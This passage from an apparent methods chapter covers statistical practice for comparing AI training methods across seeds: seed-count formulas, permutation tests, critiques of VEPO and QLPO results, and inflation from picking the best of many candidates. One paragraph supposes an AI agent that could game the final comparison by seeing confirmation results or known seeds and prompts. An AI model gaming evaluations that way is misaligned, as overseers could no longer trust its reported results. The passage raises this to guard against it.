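Let σ be the standard deviation between runs of one method. With n runs of each method, chance alone gives the difference between the two averages a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). A test with a 5% threshold finds a difference if the observed gap is more than 1.96 of these standard deviations. A real difference of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because luck would push the observed gap below the threshold as often as above it. To pass 80% of the time, the real difference Δ must be another 0.84 standard deviations larger. This gives

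Δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) × σ√(2/n),

where z_α/2 is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84. Solving for n gives the number of seeds per method:

n ≈ 2((z_α/2 + z_β)σ/Δ)².

The chance of detecting a difference that exists is the test's *power*. For 90% power, z_β is 1.28.

Verma applies this formula with a σ of 5 points and 80% power. A 5-point gain needs 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain needs 44 and a 2-point gain needs about 99. Halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds. Verma describes the 5 points as the spread between runs with different seeds, which is the right kind for this formula. (One caption in the same chapter says that three seeds are enough to defend a 5-point gain, but the formula and the accompanying table both call for 16. With three seeds per method, a test would detect a real gain of that size only about 16% of the time.)

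Assuming 90% power and a σ of 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos would need about 11 seeds per method to detect a 6.3-point effect and about 40 to detect a 3.2-point effect, both more than they could run. These figures are very uncertain. Across the 95% interval for σ, the number of seeds per method needed to detect the larger effect ranges from three to about 400.

Reducing σ can take less compute than adding seeds. Verma found that training with 4-bit numbers gave a σ about three times lower than training with 16-bit numbers, which reduced the required seeds from 56 to about 7. However, those runs compare the methods under 4-bit training, which may not be what the developer plans to use. A larger test also reduces σ, but only the part that comes from testing. If a 500-question test contributes a standard deviation of 2.2 points to Verma's σ of 5, testing accounts for about a fifth of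 the variance (2.2² out of 5²), so even a perfect test would reduce the number of seeds by only a fifth.

### Shuffling whole curves

A *permutation test* compares methods without assuming that random variation between runs follows a bell curve, a random walk or any other model. If the methods are equal, the labels "A" and "B" on the runs are arbitrary, so the team can reassign them and count how often the result is at least as strong as the original.

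With five runs of each method, there are 252 ways to choose which five runs are labelled A. The team picks a statistic in advance, such as the largest gap between the two average curves at any checkpoint, and calculates it for all 252 labellings. The p-value is the share of labellings in which the statistic is at least as large as it is with the true labels. Each run keeps its whole curve when its label changes, so the p-value accounts for luck that lasts through a run. Searching ten checkpoints for the largest gap doesn't make the p-value too small, because the team makes the same search in every labelling.

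The length of the lead would be a poor statistic for the team to use. If the gaps behave like a random walk, a lead at all ten checkpoints would typically give a p-value of around 0.35.

In a permutation test, the number of runs limits how small the p-value can be. Even if every run of one method beats every run of the other, two ways of assigning the method labels to the runs give a result that extreme, one favouring each method. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore two divided by the total number of possible assignments. A paired test swaps labels only within each pair, which allows fewer assignments and so raises that minimum.

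| Runs per method | Labellings | Smallest two-sided p | Smallest p with paired seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

With three runs per method, no gap is large enough to reach the 5% threshold unless the test assumes that the scores follow a bell curve. A t-test makes this assumption, so it can give a much smaller p-value from the same runs.

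### An example with invented scores

Suppose the team trains five models with each method, using different seeds for all ten, and averages the last three checkpoints of each run. The scores below are invented percentages of prompts handled properly.

| Run | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.1 | 82.0 |
| 2 | 84.9 | 83.1 |
| 3 | 87.0 | 81.5 |
| 4 | 85.6 | 82.6 |
| 5 | 78.4 | 81.8 |
| Average | 84.4 | 82.2 |
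| Standard deviation | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Worst run | 78.4 | 81.5 |

A's average is 2.2 points higher than B's, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to 6.4. In 58 of the 252 ways to label five of the ten runs A and the other five B, the averages differ by at least 2.2 points, so the permutation test gives p = 0.23. Four of A's runs beat all of B's, but A's fifth run was the worst of the ten.

The result depends heavily on the fifth run. Without it, A's lead would grow to 3.7 points and the p-value would fall to 0.008. Something may have gone wrong in that run, but occasional failures make a method worse. Patterson and colleagues advise caution about dropping outliers, and in safety training the bad run may be the most important result. The team has to set any rule for excluding runs, such as those with a hardware failure, before the runs are scored.

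Comparing medians would reduce the bad run's influence but not eliminate it. The median is 85.6 for A and 82.0 for B, a gap of 3.6 points. Because an average or a median can hide a bad run, the report should give all ten scores, or at least the average difference, its interval and each method's worst run.

If the true difference is 2.2 points and the spread stays the same, the formula gives about 20 runs of each method. Before doing these runs, the team should look at what the fifth model got wrong, since an unsafe answer may matter much more than an unnecessary refusal.

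### A gain larger than the seed spread, and one smaller

VEPO, the method in *The Illusion of Diversity*, changes GRPO to emphasize correct solutions that the model rarely produces. On three paired seeds, it beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points with a 7-billion-parameter one. QLPO's three-seed results with two other models are quite different. The table compares each average difference with the typical standard deviation between seeds. The intervals treat the runs as unpaired.

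| Result | Average difference | Difference ÷ seed spread | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEPO accuracy, 1.5B | +2.2 points | 4.1 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| VEPO accuracy, 7B | +2.2 points | 5.2 | 1.2 to 3.2 |
| QLPO accuracy, 7B | +0.3 points | 0.7 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| QLPO accuracy, 3B | +0.4 points | 0.6 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| QLPO answer length, 7B | −2,503 tokens | 2.6 | −4,742 to −264 |
| QLPO answer length, 3B | −1,024 tokens | 4.7 | −1,531 to −517 |

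VEPO won all three comparisons, but that alone is weak evidence, since one or the other of two equally good methods would win all three 25% of the time. The size and consistency of the gains make the case convincing. If the gains had been 0.1, 2.4 and 4.1 points, VEPO would have had the same three wins and the same average, but the paired 95% interval would run from −2.8 to 7.2. With the actual gains for the smaller model, it runs from 1.8 to 2.6.

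Even if the true spread between seeds were 0.9 points, near the top of the range estimated earlier, a 2.2-point difference would be three standard errors from zero with either model. The paper makes no strong claim of statistical significance across seeds.

Uneven tuning is a more serious concern. The researchers tried five values of VEPO's extra setting, with one run each, and kept the best. If all five values had been equally good, picking the best run would have added about 0.6 points by luck, well short of the 2.2-point gain. They also gave the same tuning budget to a simplified version of VEPO that treats all correct answers alike, and VEPO beat it by 1.1 to 1.5 points on every seed. Tuning could account for part of the gain, but probably not most of it.

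Chen and colleagues describe QLPO's accuracy differences as small relative to the variation between seeds. This supports the claim that QLPO does little harm to accuracy. The intervals rule out losses of more than 0.7 points for the larger model and 1.1 for the smaller, but they don't show that accuracy is unchanged.

The reduction in length is much better established. The averages and standard deviations imply that every QLPO run gave shorter answers than every GRPO run, because with three runs no value can be more than 1.15 standard deviations from the average. A permutation test would still give p = 0.10 for each model, the lowest value possible with three runs per method. The exact size of the reduction is also uncertain, especially for the 7-billion-parameter model.

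Kirouane and Petrocheilos report an even clearer case. None of 1,000 reasoning traces from their original model were in Greek, compared with about 98% after fine-tuning. Unlike accuracy, the share in Greek hardly depended on the seed. Teams that can run only a few seeds can learn most from outcomes like this, where the expected effect is much larger than the spread between runs.

### Results on several tasks

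An average over tasks can depend heavily on one of them. In VEPO's main results for the smaller model, the gain ranged from 0.1 points on one mathematics contest to 5.9 on another. Without the largest gain, the average falls from 2.2 to 1.4 points. The median gain is 2.0, so the conclusion still holds, but readers can't tell that from the average alone.

Williams discusses the Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each task and compares their ranks. A task with unusually large differences therefore has no more influence than any other. With two methods, the test amounts to counting wins, and VEPO's six wins on six tasks would give a p-value of about 0.03.

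That calculation treats the task as the random factor, so it estimates how the methods would do on another task of the same kind. It doesn't account for variation between seeds, because all six scores for a run come from one model. To account for both tasks and seeds, the team can reduce each run to one robust number, such as its median gain across tasks over a fixed reference, and compare these numbers between runs. For safety tests, the team should also report the worst task, because a robust summary can hide a severe failure on one task.

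### Choosing the best of many methods

Suppose a team tests 20 new methods against its current one, and all 21 are equally good. If the team runs each method once, the current method will finish first only one time in 21, so about 95% of the time a new method will seem to be an improvement.

de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, calculate how much choosing the winner inflates its score when several equally good models take the same test. The same formula applies to equally good methods with n seeds each, if their luck is independent and follows a bell curve. The highest of K averages is too high by about

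σ × g(K)/√n,

where g(K) is the average value of the largest of K random draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.9 for 20 methods. If the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points, the best of 20 equal methods will look 3.7 points better than it is with one run each, or 1.7 points better with five. de la Pena and colleagues also prove that real differences between candidates can't make the expected premium from selection larger than it would be if all were equal.

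One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by 20. The stricter threshold of 0.25% keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but by the seed-count formula it nearly doubles the number of runs needed per method. A permutation test needs at least six runs of each method to reach 0.25%, which comes to 126 runs for the 20 methods and the current one.

Selecting first and confirming afterward usually takes fewer runs. The team could run each candidate twice, pick the best, and then run the winner and the current method five more times each with new seeds. This takes 50 runs in total. The selection can't inflate the second set of scores, so the ordinary 5% threshold applies to them.

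This matters more when AI agents propose and test the methods, because they can produce far more candidates than a human team. The best of 1,000 equal methods, with one run each and the same 2-point spread, would look about 6.5 points better than it is. Confirming one winner takes the same amount of compute however many candidates there were. But the agent must not be able to see the confirmation results and try again, or they become part of the search. The team also needs a record of every method the agent tried, including failures, to judge how much of the winner's lead could be luck.

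Fixed seeds for the final comparison don't solve this problem if the agent knows them. It could find a method that works well only with those seeds. The same applies to test prompts, so both should be new.

### When a run is too expensive to repeat

A developer may be able to afford to train a very large model only once with each method, or only once in total, and so can't follow a rule that requires 16 runs. But training a smaller model several times may cost less than one more large run, and it lets the developer estimate σ, which is impossible from a single large run.

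Smaller replications are most convincing when they give similar results at several sizes, as VEPO's did at two. They can still mislead, because the spread between seeds may change with size, and a method that wins with little compute can lose with more. Suppose one large run of A beats one large run of B by 3 points, and small runs have a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds. If the large runs vary by the same amount, the 95% interval for the difference is 0.2 to 5.8 points. If they vary by 2 points, it is −2.5 to 8.5.

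*QLPO* gives an example of this problem. Chen and colleagues repeated the training for two of their five models but report no repeats for the other three, which include the two largest (30 and 32 billion parameters). QLPO shortened those two models' answers by 25% and 28% on average. If length varies between seeds by the same percentage as in the smaller models, these reductions are 1.5 and 1.8 standard deviations of the difference between two single runs. Neither result would be convincing alone, but both agree with the repeated experiments, and answers became shorter for all five models.

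A developer can also reuse old runs. If it already has 100 comparable runs of its current method, it needs only nine runs of a new one to compare the two as precisely as it could with 16 of each. The old runs must have used the same code, data and tests, which is hard to ensure when a project changes quickly. Runs that differ in something besides the method being compared can sometimes serve as repeats too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos pooled their 15 models this way to estimate the effect of a second training phase, and a permutation test gave p = 0.0008.

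A team that tries fewer methods can repeat each one more times. The table shows what a team could expect from 100 runs if the methods' real quality has a standard deviation of 1 point and luck has a standard deviation of 2 points per run. Both advantages in the table are relative to the average candidate.

| Methods tried | Runs of each | Apparent advantage of the winner | Real advantage of the winner |
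|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 20 | 5 | 2.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 10 | 1.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 20 | 1.3 points | 1.1 points |

Testing 100 methods once each produces the winner with the largest measured advantage, but about four-fifths of that advantage is luck. Testing 20 methods five times each finds a slightly better method and estimates its advantage much more accurately. The differences in real advantage are modest, so a team that only wants a good method loses little by testing many methods once, but a team that wants to publish how much better its method is has a much stronger reason to repeat its runs.

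A developer that can't do any of this can still say plainly what it did. Verma would call a 5-point gain from 16 seeds a result if its interval excludes zero, and a 2-point gain from one seed "a hope". A developer may reasonably act on such a hope when it has to pick one method and has no better evidence. Its report should then state that each method had one run, give the best available estimate of the spread between seeds, and describe the winner as the better of two models.
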